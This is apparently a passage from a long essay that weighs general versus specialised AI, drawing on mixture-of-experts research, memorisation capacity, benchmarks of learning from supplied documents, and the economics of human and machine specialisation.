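Goldfeder and colleagues also see support for specialisation in generalist systems. Many large language models now use a mixture of experts, in which only a few of many sub-networks process each piece of input. The researchers call such models a "technological acknowledgment" that tasks compete for a model's capacity, and say that these models perform best through internal specialisation.

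A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. In an ordinary model, every token uses all of a layer's parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, the designers replace part of the layer with several parallel sub-networks, the experts, and add a small router. For each token $x$, the router scores every expert, keeps the few with the highest scores, and converts those scores into weights that add up to 1. The output is

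$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\, E_i(x),$$

where $T$ is the set of chosen experts, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i(x)$ is its weight. If the router keeps two experts with scores of 2 and 1, their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27.

The router selects experts separately for each token in each layer, so a single paragraph may use most of them. No one assigns subjects such as law to particular experts. The router and the experts are trained together, usually with a penalty that discourages leaving some experts idle. The design is attractive because it saves computation. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes Mixtral, an early open model with eight experts per layer. Its router selects two of them for each token, so the model uses only 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters at a time.

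Jiang and colleagues looked for experts that specialised in particular subjects and, to their surprise, saw no obvious pattern. The router sent arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy documents to the experts in very similar proportions. It seemed to respond more to syntax, for example always sending the indentation in code to the same experts. *OLMoE* (2024) found clearer specialisation in a model with 64 smaller experts per layer, some of which dealt exclusively with certain tokens, especially in code and arXiv papers.

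However, a more recent paper, *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), examined three models on questions from nine subject areas. In each layer it reported in detail, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received up to 70.5 per cent of the router's total weight, whatever the subject. Switching off the committee in a single layer of one model reduced the model's share of correct answers from 39 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent, depending on the layer. The paper did not systematically compare this with switching off other experts, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret.

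Models differ in how far they use different experts for different domains. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) scored this in *DBES*, from 0 for identical use to 1 for no overlap. On legal text, one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models scored 0.56, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.39 and GLM-4.6 scored 0.38. On medical text, the Qwen3 model scored 0.58, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.31 and GLM-4.6 scored 0.39.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) repeated the Mixtral test on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. A few experts received far more text from one source than its share of the total, but most received text from each source roughly in proportion. For each expert, Lasy and colleagues also identified the 20 text features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and grouped them by meaning. An expert in one subject should have all 20 features in one group, while random features would fall into about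 17 groups. The average was 11 groups, so a typical expert handles a collection of small, mostly unrelated topics. This is possibly because unrelated topics rarely occur together and can therefore share an expert without interfering with each other.

The most detailed evidence comes from individual neurons, the small units that make up each expert. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ranked neurons by how much they contributed when a model read text from a given domain. Among the top 6.25 per cent, two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 per cent of their neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24 per cent. Each expert serves several domains but leans towards some of them. Models therefore contain groups of neurons specialised for domains like medicine and mathematics, but these groups don't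 match the division into experts. Some of the specialisation also follows format, since multiple-choice questions and free text use noticeably different neurons.

Developers can make the experts divide by subject. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a model that restricted all the tokens of a document to the same limited pool of experts, and groups of experts for subjects like mathematics and code emerged. With only the most relevant quarter of its experts, the model lost about 1 percentage point on subject tests, while a standard model lost 10. With an eighth, it lost about 3 and the standard model lost 15. This helps anyone who wants a medical model that fits on a small computer.

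However, the complete model did no better than the standard one. It scored 42.8 to the standard model's 42.4 on a broad test of knowledge, and 12.0 to 13.9 on school mathematics. If models got their ability from dividing the work by subject, a model forced to divide it that way should have scored higher. These models were small, using about a billion parameters at a time, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

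The success of mixture-of-experts models shows that using every parameter for every token is wasteful. But it is a weak argument for separate specialist systems, because the experts train together, share the rest of the network, and end up in a single generalist product. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a system that folds both proteins and laundry might match the protein specialist if it developed specialisation internally. That is a large concession, since a single AI could then do both tasks.

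### Capability as accumulated content

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson argued that most of a mind's capability lies in its content, the large stock of facts, skills and special-purpose methods it has gathered, rather than in its architecture, the basic methods by which it works. His case doesn't depend on theorems or on the design of neural networks. He thought AI researchers overrated architecture, and he praised Cyc, Lenat's long project to encode everyday knowledge by hand, for taking content seriously. In a 2011 blog post he compared intelligence to "betterness", arguing that although people are better or worse at many things, nobody expects to find a single quantity of betterness and increase it.

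If advanced AI needs specialised expertise, progress comes from many improvements, most of them small and useful in only one area. A team with a clever new architecture would still have to gather or buy the content that others had built up.

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero counted against the case for specialisation. In 2017 this DeepMind program learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself, without needing the expertise people had built up over centuries. Within three days it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Hanson replied that computer science has long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero an impressive addition to these tools, but thought that together they were still nowhere near a general intelligence.

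The language models that followed fit less easily into that collection, because a single model can now do paid work in many fields. They contain an enormous amount of content, as Hanson would expect, but one developer can put most of it into a model within months.

Hanson's view also supports specialist systems less than it seems to. It explains why a capable system needs access to a great deal of expertise, but not why cardiology and contract law should be in separate systems, since a large model can hold both.

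### Many bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, offered a reason to keep systems separate. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that highly advanced AI could take the form of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. A translation service, for example, translates a document and stops. It needs no goals beyond translating the document and no knowledge of how to run a company.

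Drexler expected AI services to do more and more of the tasks involved in developing new services. One might collect training data, another propose designs and another test the results. Together, the services could then supply almost any ability on demand, although none of them would be a general agent. Drexler called this Comprehensive AI Services. He thought it would be safer than building one agent with broad goals, and would naturally extend engineers' usual practice of building systems for particular purposes.

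One objection is that agents are more useful than "tool AIs", which only provide information or carry out narrow requests. Gwern Branwen made this argument in a 2016 essay. A system that can act may also choose which data to gather, which experiment to run and what to think about next, so it should learn faster as well as save its owner work. Companies would then have a strong incentive to turn their tools into agents.

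Bounded services also need someone to set their boundaries. A company can easily specify the translation of a contract, but it would struggle to specify in advance all the services needed to decide whether to enter a new market, because what it learns halfway through may change the question. Ngo's example of the chief executive is difficult for Drexler for the same reason. Drexler could answer that a planning service might propose options for people to choose from, but that service would need broad knowledge and much general reasoning.

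Since 2019, developers have mostly built broad models and then adapted them to particular services. A law firm that wants one service for translation and another for contract review can use the same model for both, with different instructions, documents and permissions. Many of Drexler's boundaries survive in this arrangement, but they are in the harness, the software around the model. The translation service can't send an email if the firm hasn't given it an email account, even though the underlying model can write emails.

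## The case for a general reasoner that looks expertise up

A law firm that runs translation and contract review on one model assumes the model can get the expertise it needs from documents the firm supplies. Some researchers would go much further and keep most expertise outside the model. They agree with Hanson and Lenat that difficult work requires a lot of knowledge, but they don't think the model's parameters have to contain it beforehand. Retrieval products for lawyers and doctors already partly depend on this idea.

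### The cognitive core

Cotton-Barratt treats knowledge and reasoning as two dimensions, which allows for a general reasoner that looks expertise up. In this account, "crystallized knowledge" includes any data a system can consult while it works, and a book is the purest example. A small model with a good library therefore has as much knowledge available as a large model that has memorised the library, but it is slower because it has to find the right page and read it.

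The library can also grow. Cotton-Barratt describes a loop in which a system works something out, stores the result and starts its next attempt with more knowledge. AlphaGo did this when it trained on games against itself, because each improvement in its neural network also improved its search. Cotton-Barratt thought the language models of early 2025 were close to completing the loop, but they lacked the clear feedback of a won or lost game and had far more things to try.

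Andrej Karpathy, who helped to found OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla, has described the kind of model that could do the reasoning, which he calls the cognitive core. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes his definition of it as a model with a few billion parameters "that maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability".

In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karpathy said that pretraining does two unrelated things. It fills a model with knowledge and develops general procedures, such as the ability to pick up a new pattern from a prompt. He wants to keep the procedures and remove much of the knowledge, because he suspects it is holding models back. He thinks they rely too much on what they remember and do badly when a task differs from anything on the internet. People are poor at memorising, and Karpathy considers this an advantage because it forces them to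 look for patterns.

Karpathy also thinks models make better use of text in their prompt than of text they saw in training. He compares the parameters to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the prompt to working memory. A model asked about a book will often give a roughly correct answer, but it does much better with the full chapter in its prompt. According to his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has about 0.07 bits of parameter storage for each of the 15 trillion tokens it was trained on. When it reads a prompt, it holds about 320 kilobytes of temporary data per token, which is 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage, not understanding, but they make Karpathy's comparison plausible.

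Karpathy guesses that a core with a billion parameters could be very good within 20 years. The largest models now have around a trillion, but he thinks they use most of that capacity to memorise text, much of it junk. Better training data would let a smaller model learn the useful part. Patel thinks the core might be even smaller. Karpathy doesn't want to go much lower, and he would keep some basic knowledge in it, because a model that had to look up everything couldn't reason through anything internally.

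The software engineer Sean Goedecke likes the idea of a cognitive core, partly because a model small enough to run constantly on a phone could do all sorts of minor jobs for almost nothing. It could look up background facts with a quick search, which Goedecke thinks would be orders of magnitude cheaper than training a model to know them. But he says the main reason to doubt the idea is that reasoning itself might require a lot of background knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum's knowledge threshold raises the same doubt, and nobody has measured where that threshold lies for most professions.

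### How much a model can store

If models had no room for expert knowledge, they would have to look it up. Researchers have tried to measure how much knowledge models can hold.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented facts, such as the birthplaces and employers of people who don't exist. Because they had generated the facts, they knew how many bits of information the facts contained and could measure how much of it a model had learned. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives their result as approximately 2 bits per parameter. That figure applies when a model sees each fact about 1,000 times in training. Allen-Zhu and Li found roughly half as much with 100 exposures.

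Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random data instead. Random sequences have no patterns, so a model can predict them only if it has memorised them. Morris and colleagues trained models on larger and larger sets of random sequences until the total amount memorised stopped rising. The maximum was about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the procedure with random labels and found only 0.78 bits per parameter. The measured capacity depends a good deal on what the model has to memorise and how it trains.

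These estimates are still good enough for a rough calculation. Harvard's Caselaw Access Project has digitised about 6.7 million published decisions of American courts. Suppose that a useful memory of a decision takes 1,000 bits. English text compresses to something like one bit per character, so this is enough for a paragraph that covers the dispute, the ruling and the main reason for it. At 2 bits per parameter, the model needs

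$$\frac{6.7 \text{ million} \times 1{,}000 \text{ bits}}{2 \text{ bits per parameter}} = 3.35 \text{ billion parameters}.$$

Storing these summaries would take 1.9 billion parameters using Morris and colleagues' figure, or 8.6 billion using the lowest capacity estimate. A model with a trillion parameters could therefore store them in less than 1 per cent of its capacity. The full text of the decisions might also fit, since it fills roughly 40 million pages and, at 2,500 characters a page, would take about 50 billion parameters, or 5 per cent of the model.

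So a large model has enough space to store the summaries of case law. Karpathy's core would have to look case law up, because a billion parameters at 2 bits each could hold less than a third of the summaries, even if it used no space for English.

Large models have a different problem, which is that they only memorise facts that appear often enough in training. A famous Supreme Court ruling might appear thousands of times, but an obscure county court decision may appear once or twice. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also reports an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database. Even if a model has memorised a decision perfectly, its memory won't include the fact that a higher court overturned it last week. Looking things up therefore makes the most sense for facts that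 are rare or change, and for passages that someone needs to quote exactly.

### Learning from a supplied text

A system that has found the right book still has to learn from it. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues ran an early test of this using Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. They gave language models a grammar, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, and asked them to translate new sentences. The models did worse than a person who had studied the same materials. A year later Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could read the whole grammar at once, did about as well as that person.

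Seth Aycock and colleagues later tested the parts of the Kalamang textbook separately. They found that almost all the benefit to the model came from the translated example sentences, and that the grammar explanations added very little. A tax law textbook consists mostly of explanations, so the Kalamang result was less encouraging than it first seemed.

Models have improved greatly since then, and newer tests are much harder. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked experts to write 500 long documents containing knowledge that models could not have learned in pretraining. Some experts invented material, such as a fictional country's legal system and its precedents. Others altered real material or chose very new or obscure sources. They then wrote 1,899 tasks that a reader could do using only the documents, with an average of 16.6 yes-or-no marking criteria per task. GPT-5.1 marked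 the answers, and human checkers found its marking right more than 90 per cent of the time. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks, so the knowledge was new to it.

Dou and colleagues report the all-pass rate, the share of tasks on which a system meets every criterion. GPT-5.1 did best at 23.7 per cent, and ten leading models averaged 17.2 per cent. One task supplied the manual for a fictional fleet of delivery drones and asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods using a command that would bypass the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, which wasn't in the manual. But the workflow it wrote left out the mandatory airspace request and the delivery details, and its response met only two of the task's four criteria.

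The models did better when the document stated rules for them to apply. Every model solved more than 29 per cent of the tasks on regulations and other legal provisions, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40 per cent. They did much worse on legal advice tasks, where they had to weigh evidence and decide which principles mattered. They did worst on tasks that required finding a pattern in data or working inside a simulation, averaging about 11 per cent. Longer documents also lowered scores.

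Scores have risen slowly. In May 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) ranked GPT-5.4 first with 27.9 per cent. In September, Tencent's Hy4-preview scored 27.6 per cent and Moonshot's Kimi K3 27.0 per cent. The strongest models of late 2026 may well score higher.

An all-pass rate, which counts a task as failed if the system misses any criterion, makes the failures look worse than they are. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 met 76 per cent of the individual criteria but passed fewer than 23 per cent of the tasks. On 281 tasks it missed only one criterion. A typical task has 17 criteria. A system with an independent 76 per cent chance of meeting each one would pass only about 1 per cent of such tasks, and it would need a chance of about 96 per cent on each to pass half of them.

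About three-quarters of those single misses broke a local rule in the document, usually one the user's request had not mentioned, and had little to do with facts. For example, a manual for monitoring a computer system might require a particular warning whenever an event number is missing. When a user asks the model to record anything unusual, it identifies the gap but leaves out the warning. Zhong and colleagues tried twelve methods for searching the document or checking the answer, and none raised the all-pass rate by more than one percentage point. Asking the model to list the document's rules before answering, and then check its draft against them, raised the rate to 28.1 per cent.

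Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Answer*, got a similar result on CL-bench Life, which uses everyday material such as group chats and fitness logs. In one task, a user supplies fifty chess games and mentions being uncomfortable with chess notation. Two messages later the user asks which moves would have been better, and all four models tested answered in chess notation. The models, which included GPT-6-Luna and Kimi K3, solved an average of 14.6 per cent of all tasks when they answered directly and 21.0 per cent with a procedure that first lists what the answer has to include and what the model must look for.

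Both results count against the view that the main problem is finding the right document. The models had the document and still missed what mattered, and knowing which details in a long document will matter is a large part of expertise. But the gains came from instructions that work for any subject, so at least part of the missing skill is general. A specialist model trained on drone manuals might also have overlooked an unusual rule in this one.

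Training can also improve this skill. For *Learning to Learn from Context*, the AllSpark Team (2026) took about 3,500 public documents, including court opinions and company filings, and changed their names and numbers so that memory would not help. A large model wrote questions about them, and the team kept only those that models could answer much better with the document than without it. Training on about 10,000 of these examples raised a 35-billion-parameter model's score on CL-bench from 13.7 to 24.6 per cent, slightly above the score of the 2.4-trillion-parameter model whose answers it had learned from. Its score on SimpleQA, which tests memory for facts, barely changed.

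Karpathy would presumably like this result, since the small model caught up with one about seventy times its size without learning more facts. But the training documents matched most of CL-bench's categories. On CL-bench Life, which differs more from the training material, the small model trailed the large one, 13.8 per cent to 17.3. The experiment also didn't test whether a model can keep the skill when knowledge is removed, which a cognitive core requires. A model with 35 billion parameters still contains a great deal of chemistry and law, and it may need that knowledge to understand what it reads.

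### Expertise that nobody wrote down

A general reasoner can't look up expertise that nobody has written down. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that it is impossible to become good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise. Reed is mainly attacking the idea that automated AI research would quickly produce a system that is superhuman at everything, but the argument also applies to a system that relies on looking things up.

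For most jobs, Reed says, the written record describes the work or gives advice about it, and does not show the steps of somebody doing it. Learning from such a record is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the great exception because the text of a program is the work itself, and Reed thinks this helps to explain why models became good at it so early. But "there is no Github for closing a Series B", or for negotiating with an armed group. (GitHub is a website where programmers publish their code, and a Series B is a round of investment in a young company.)

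Timothy B. Lee made a related argument in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, late 2023). He imagines a physics student who reaches the frontier of the subject after 20 textbooks and would gain very little from another 180. Going further takes experiments, such as Thomas Edison's tests of 1,600 materials in search of a good light-bulb filament. Much valuable knowledge is also in the heads and private files of people with no reason to share it. Lee therefore expects rocket companies, or their partners, to build the best AI for designing rockets.

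Defenders of general reasoning reply that a better learner might need far fewer examples, as people do. Reed is right that this doesn't help where the relevant data does not exist at all, but for a lot of office work some data does exist. A law firm's files contain ten years of drafts, objections from the other side and final agreements, which are much closer to a record of the work than any textbook. The firm can give a system access to them without training a new model. The private knowledge Lee describes then becomes a matter of who has permission to read the files. That knowledge gives the firm an advantage, but the firm could use the same general model as everyone else.

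Another reply is that systems could practise in simulations. Reed doubts that they could tell whether they were improving, and points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. Reed also suspects that some information does not exist until people act. A simulation can't show whether customers will want a new product if they don't yet know themselves. This seems right for product launches and elections, but the objection is weaker in mathematics or engineering, where a computer can check a proof or calculate whether a bridge will stand.

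Reasoning may also reduce trial and error. When Lee put the problem to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that a smarter designer could choose a structure that works even if some measurements are slightly wrong, much as Lego bricks fit together without anyone measuring them. Somebody would still have to test the structure, but perhaps only a few times.

The most promising reply is that a system can learn on the job, as a new employee does. Reed objects that researchers shut away in a data centre couldn't develop a good method for this without varied real problems to test it on. A system already at work in many companies would encounter such problems. It might also gain experience faster than any person, because hundreds of copies could work at once and share notes, if their clients allowed it. Reed expects capabilities to spread through this sort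 of deployment, and mainly disputes that it will be quick.

Current models are not very good at keeping what they learn. Karpathy points out that they start each session from the same point and have nothing like the process by which people seem to form lasting memories of the day's events during sleep. A harness can save notes for the next session, which helps when the lesson is easy to put into words. Expert judgement often isn't, although the engineers who built PUFF wrote some of it down.

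ARC-AGI-3 tests learning from experience by putting a system in unfamiliar game-like environments, where it has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The designers left out the cultural knowledge that models usually rely on, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent, up from the previous record of 7.8 per cent, set by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes some of the earlier difficulty to the harness, the software that ran the model. It had been deleting GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time.

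Models can therefore learn something from practice without specialised training, and they are getting better at it. But much professional work, such as drafting contracts, lacks the immediate feedback that a game gives after every move.

### Where the predictions differ

The three views, in their strong forms, lead to different predictions on five points.

| Point | General reasoning | Specialisation | A reasoner that looks things up |
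|---|---|---|---|
| Why people specialise | Human lives are short, which need not limit a machine | Any learner does better by concentrating on one kind of task | People read slowly and forget, so they must learn a field in advance |
| Training in one domain | Improves performance in most other domains | Helps closely related domains and may harm the rest | Improves reasoning elsewhere but supplies no facts |
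| Generalist and specialist systems built on equal budgets | The generalist is level or ahead, especially on unfamiliar problems | The specialist stays ahead in its own domain | The two are about level once they have the same documents and tools |
| Legal work | Strong reasoning makes up for most gaps in legal knowledge | A system needs training in law and practice on legal tasks | A system that remembers little law does well if it can search the law |
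| Physical work | A good enough general learner acquires manual skills too | Manual skills need their own data and practice | Looking things up helps less than in office work, because manuals leave out much of the skill |

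## Why people specialise and whether the reasons apply to AI

Most people who earn a living from their expertise have one profession. Economists explain this mainly by people's limited time, which may not constrain a machine in the same way.

### Spreading the cost of a skill

In *Specialization and Human Capital* (1983), the economist Sherwin Rosen treated learning a skill as a fixed cost. Training as a surgeon costs the same whether the surgeon operates twice a year or every day, so the return on that training rises the more the surgeon operates. Even people born with identical talents would therefore benefit from choosing different occupations and trading with each other.

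Suppose a skill takes 10,000 hours to learn and a career lasts 80,000 hours. A person who learns one skill has 70,000 hours left for work, and a person who learns four has 40,000. Four people who each learn a different skill can do 280,000 hours of skilled work between them. If each of them learned all four skills, the group would have the same skills but only 160,000 hours to use them.

A developer could put a model through the same 10,000 hours of learning once and then run a million copies. Divided among the copies, those hours come to 36 seconds each.

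| Skills learned | Working hours left to a person | Learning hours per copy of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70,000 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 40,000 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.08 |

A person who learned eight skills would reach retirement without doing any work, whereas a model could learn a hundred and the learning time would come to one hour per copy. On these numbers, the main reason people specialise barely applies to AI.

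The example treats a skill as either present or absent, but a developer can often make a model even better at law by taking computing power away from medicine. Extra knowledge may also require extra parameters, which make every copy more expensive to run. The example also depends on there being enough work for a million copies. A model for a technique that only a dozen laboratories use can't spread its training cost over that many copies, although a general model could include the technique and cover most of its training cost with revenue from other uses.

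### Coordination and the growth of knowledge

Becker and Murphy (1994) argue in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* that the cost of coordinating specialists usually limits how far people specialise. For example, most paediatricians don't specialise in particular childhood diseases, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several doctors to find out. Specialists do exist for liver disease and cancer, which take a lot of knowledge to detect and treat.

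In Becker and Murphy's model, a team of $n$ people divides a job equally, and each person's net output is

$$y = B(H, n) - C(n).$$

$B$ is what each person produces before coordination costs. It rises with $n$, because people with fewer tasks can spend more time getting good at each, and with $H$, the general knowledge available. $C$ is the coordination cost per person, which grows with the team because there are more chances for people to misunderstand each other, shirk or hold out for a larger share. If $B$ is $100\sqrt{n}$ and $C$ is $10n$, for instance, the best team has 25 people. Halving $C$ raises that to 100, and so does doubling $B$ through better general knowledge. This is why Becker and Murphy expect people to specialise more as knowledge grows. They estimate that at most 15 per cent of physicians specialised in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75 per cent of American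 physicians by the time they wrote.

Copies of a model can probably coordinate more easily than people, since they can read each other's notes and don't negotiate over pay. By itself, that would favour more specialisation. But $B$ rises with $n$ only because each worker has to divide limited learning time between tasks. All copies of a model share the same training, so they would gain much less from having separate skills. They might still divide a large project, with one copy reading contracts while another checks the accounts, but any copy could do either job.

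People also specialise because each generation has more to learn than the last. Inventors must learn what earlier inventors discovered before they can add to it. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2008) argues that inventors respond by studying for longer, learning a narrower field and working in teams. For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who was possibly the only person in the world who knew how.

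Jones tested this on 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999, and found birth dates for about 55,000 inventors. The average age at a first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade, and the average team grew from 1.73 inventors to 2.33. Inventors who worked alone became about 6 per cent less likely each decade to switch fields between patents. The inventors whose ages Jones could find were not a random sample, but the fall in switching doesn't rely on age data, and it appears in 34 of 36 technological categories.

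Unexpectedly, inventors in nearly all fields, from nuclear technology to furniture, received their first patent at an average age of about 29, even though there is far more to learn in some fields than in others. Average team size varied much more, from 1.41 for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs. Jones argues that people would avoid a field that demanded many extra years of study without paying more, so inventors in difficult fields study for about as long as everyone else and master a smaller part of the subject.

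Jones's argument starts from the fact that people can't hand over their knowledge as they would a machine. Everyone is born knowing very little and learns slowly. A developer can copy a trained model like any other file, so the burden of knowledge applies to each new model rather than each new worker. A single model could also contain the combined knowledge of Hoff, Mazor and Faggin.

### What is still scarce

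Computing power for training is still scarce. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. A developer therefore has to choose between more training in cardiology and more in law, even if either costs little per copy of the model. This gives the developer a reason to concentrate on the most valuable subjects.

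Good domain data is often scarce. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, the DatologyAI Team (2026) studied how to make the most of it, using collections of about 300 million tokens of music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs. They pretrained some models only on general web text and then fine-tuned them on one collection. For others, they also mixed the collection into pretraining, where it made up at most 5 per cent of the tokens. The models pretrained only on web text needed 1.4 to 1.75 times as many pretraining tokens to predict new text in the domain equally well.

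In mathematical proofs, a 1-billion-parameter model with proofs mixed into its pretraining data did better than a 3-billion-parameter model that was trained on proofs only in fine-tuning. Mixing in specialised data early closed 81 per cent of the gap between the smaller and larger models in music, but only 23 per cent in chemistry, where the text is more like ordinary web text. Early specialisation therefore helps most in subjects that general training covers badly.

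It helps because general text reduces overfitting, where a model fits the examples it has seen at the expense of new ones. During fine-tuning, the models started to overfit after about five passes through a collection. When general text surrounded the same examples, the models could see them more than 30 times and still overfit less afterwards. A developer with very little specialist data may therefore need general data to make full use of it.

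### The cost of running a large model

The cost of running a model is probably the best economic argument for small specialist models. A developer pays for training once but pays to run the model for every request. Sorting emails with a model that can also discuss medieval history and prove theorems costs more than using a small model trained only for sorting.

In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA argue for using specialised models in agents, systems that carry out tasks by calling models and software tools many times. Most of these calls are narrow and repetitive, such as pulling a date out of a message and putting it in a fixed format. Belcak and colleagues estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They suggest that companies record their agents'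 calls, group similar ones, and fine-tune a small model for each group on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. The agent would use a large model only for general reasoning or open-ended conversation.

Belcak and colleagues estimated that small specialised models could handle about 40, 60 and 70 per cent of the calls that three open-source agents make to large models. They based these estimates on reading how the agents work, and did not replace the models and measure the results.

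They also accept that economies of scale might cancel the saving. A provider can keep a general model busy with requests from thousands of customers, while one company's specialist may sit idle for most of the day. If a specialist costs a twentieth as much per request when its machine is fully occupied, it loses that advantage when the machine is busy less than a twentieth of the time. The company also has to pay people to maintain it.

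Newer evidence supports the claim that routine work doesn't need the largest models. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to pick, for each tool call an agent had to make, the cheapest of eight language models that was likely to get the call right. The system was right 78.3 per cent of the time, compared with 75.6 per cent for the best single model, and cost 59 per cent less. Larger models were not consistently better, and some with low prices per token cost more overall because their outputs were so long.

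But Agarwal and colleagues did not train any of the eight models for a particular domain, so the saving came from choosing cheaper models rather than from giving them expertise. The only specialist they built was the 67-million-parameter program that chose between the models. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes a typical price gap of about 25 to 1 between the largest and smallest models. The small models match the large ones at sorting and extracting information, but fall behind on multi-step reasoning and on specialist tasks unlike their training data.

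Domain training can sometimes remove that weakness. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) found that a small model trained to extract information from contracts had the best overall score, at a fraction of the running cost of leading general models. But the saving may be tiny. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) puts the cost of running 10,000 diagnostic cases a year at $72 with a small medical system, $110 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $128 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Choosing the small system over Gemini would save $56 a year, which would barely pay an engineer for an hour, though a hospital might still prefer it because it can keep patient records on the hospital's own computers.

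Specialists make more financial sense at very high volumes. The DatologyAI Team's 1-billion-parameter specialist costs more to train than the 3-billion-parameter model costs to fine-tune, but they calculate that it becomes cheaper overall after processing about a trillion tokens. At 1,000 tokens per request, a company with 10,000 requests a day would take about 274 years to reach that point, while one with a million requests a day would take less than three.

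Prices may also fall before the investment pays off. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen 13-fold a year. If that continued, work that needs an expensive model today would cost a twenty-fifth as much in about 15 months. Small specialist models would get cheaper to run too, but the wages of the people who build and maintain them would not fall as quickly.

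### How narrow human skill is

Research on human experts offers some support for the view that skill is narrow in itself, and not only because it takes time to learn. In a 1973 experiment by William Chase and Herbert Simon, chess players looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. The stronger player remembered far more pieces when the position came from a real game, but this advantage largely disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) takes this and similar findings as evidence that experts rely on a large stock of familiar patterns and much less on general principles.

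The chess experiment had only three participants, but it fits Feigenbaum's belief in the power of knowledge. It suggests that a machine needs to know a field's patterns as well as be able to reason, but not that each field needs its own machine.

Kilov also cites research in which surgeons' skill at one procedure did not carry over even to closely related ones. In another study, surgeons' performance on a virtual-reality simulator correlated only with their previous experience on that simulator, not with their years of practice or how many keyhole operations they had done. But a third study Kilov cites found that simulator scores were a poor guide to performance with real patients. The simulator result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since the scores may have reflected something other than surgical skill.

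If a machine's skills were equally narrow, its developer would have to train and test it on each procedure separately. Kilov thinks general AI could be an "archipelago of experts" with millions of specialised modules. These modules could still belong to one generalist system.

Other findings show that expertise can make it harder to adapt to new rules. When a new tax law replaced an old one, expert accountants had more trouble applying it than novices did. A model that has memorised the old law may have the same trouble.

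People also often fail to use knowledge they already have. In a 1980 study by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, participants had to work out how to destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. Kilov reports that only 3 of 15 participants found the answer in a version with no hint about the story, while everyone did in a version that told them to use it. An AI harness that suggests relevant comparisons might therefore achieve some of what extra training would.

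Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, takes almost the opposite view in *There are only four skills*. Lightcone's staff do everything from programming to repairing toilets. Watching them, Habryka concluded that general intelligence, followed by conscientiousness, explains most differences in performance, and that experience matters much less. Habryka divides work into design, technical, management and physical skills, and claims that someone good at one task in a group can become an expert at any other task in that group within six months. One example in the post is a very smart web designer, who could compete with the company's lawyers after three months.

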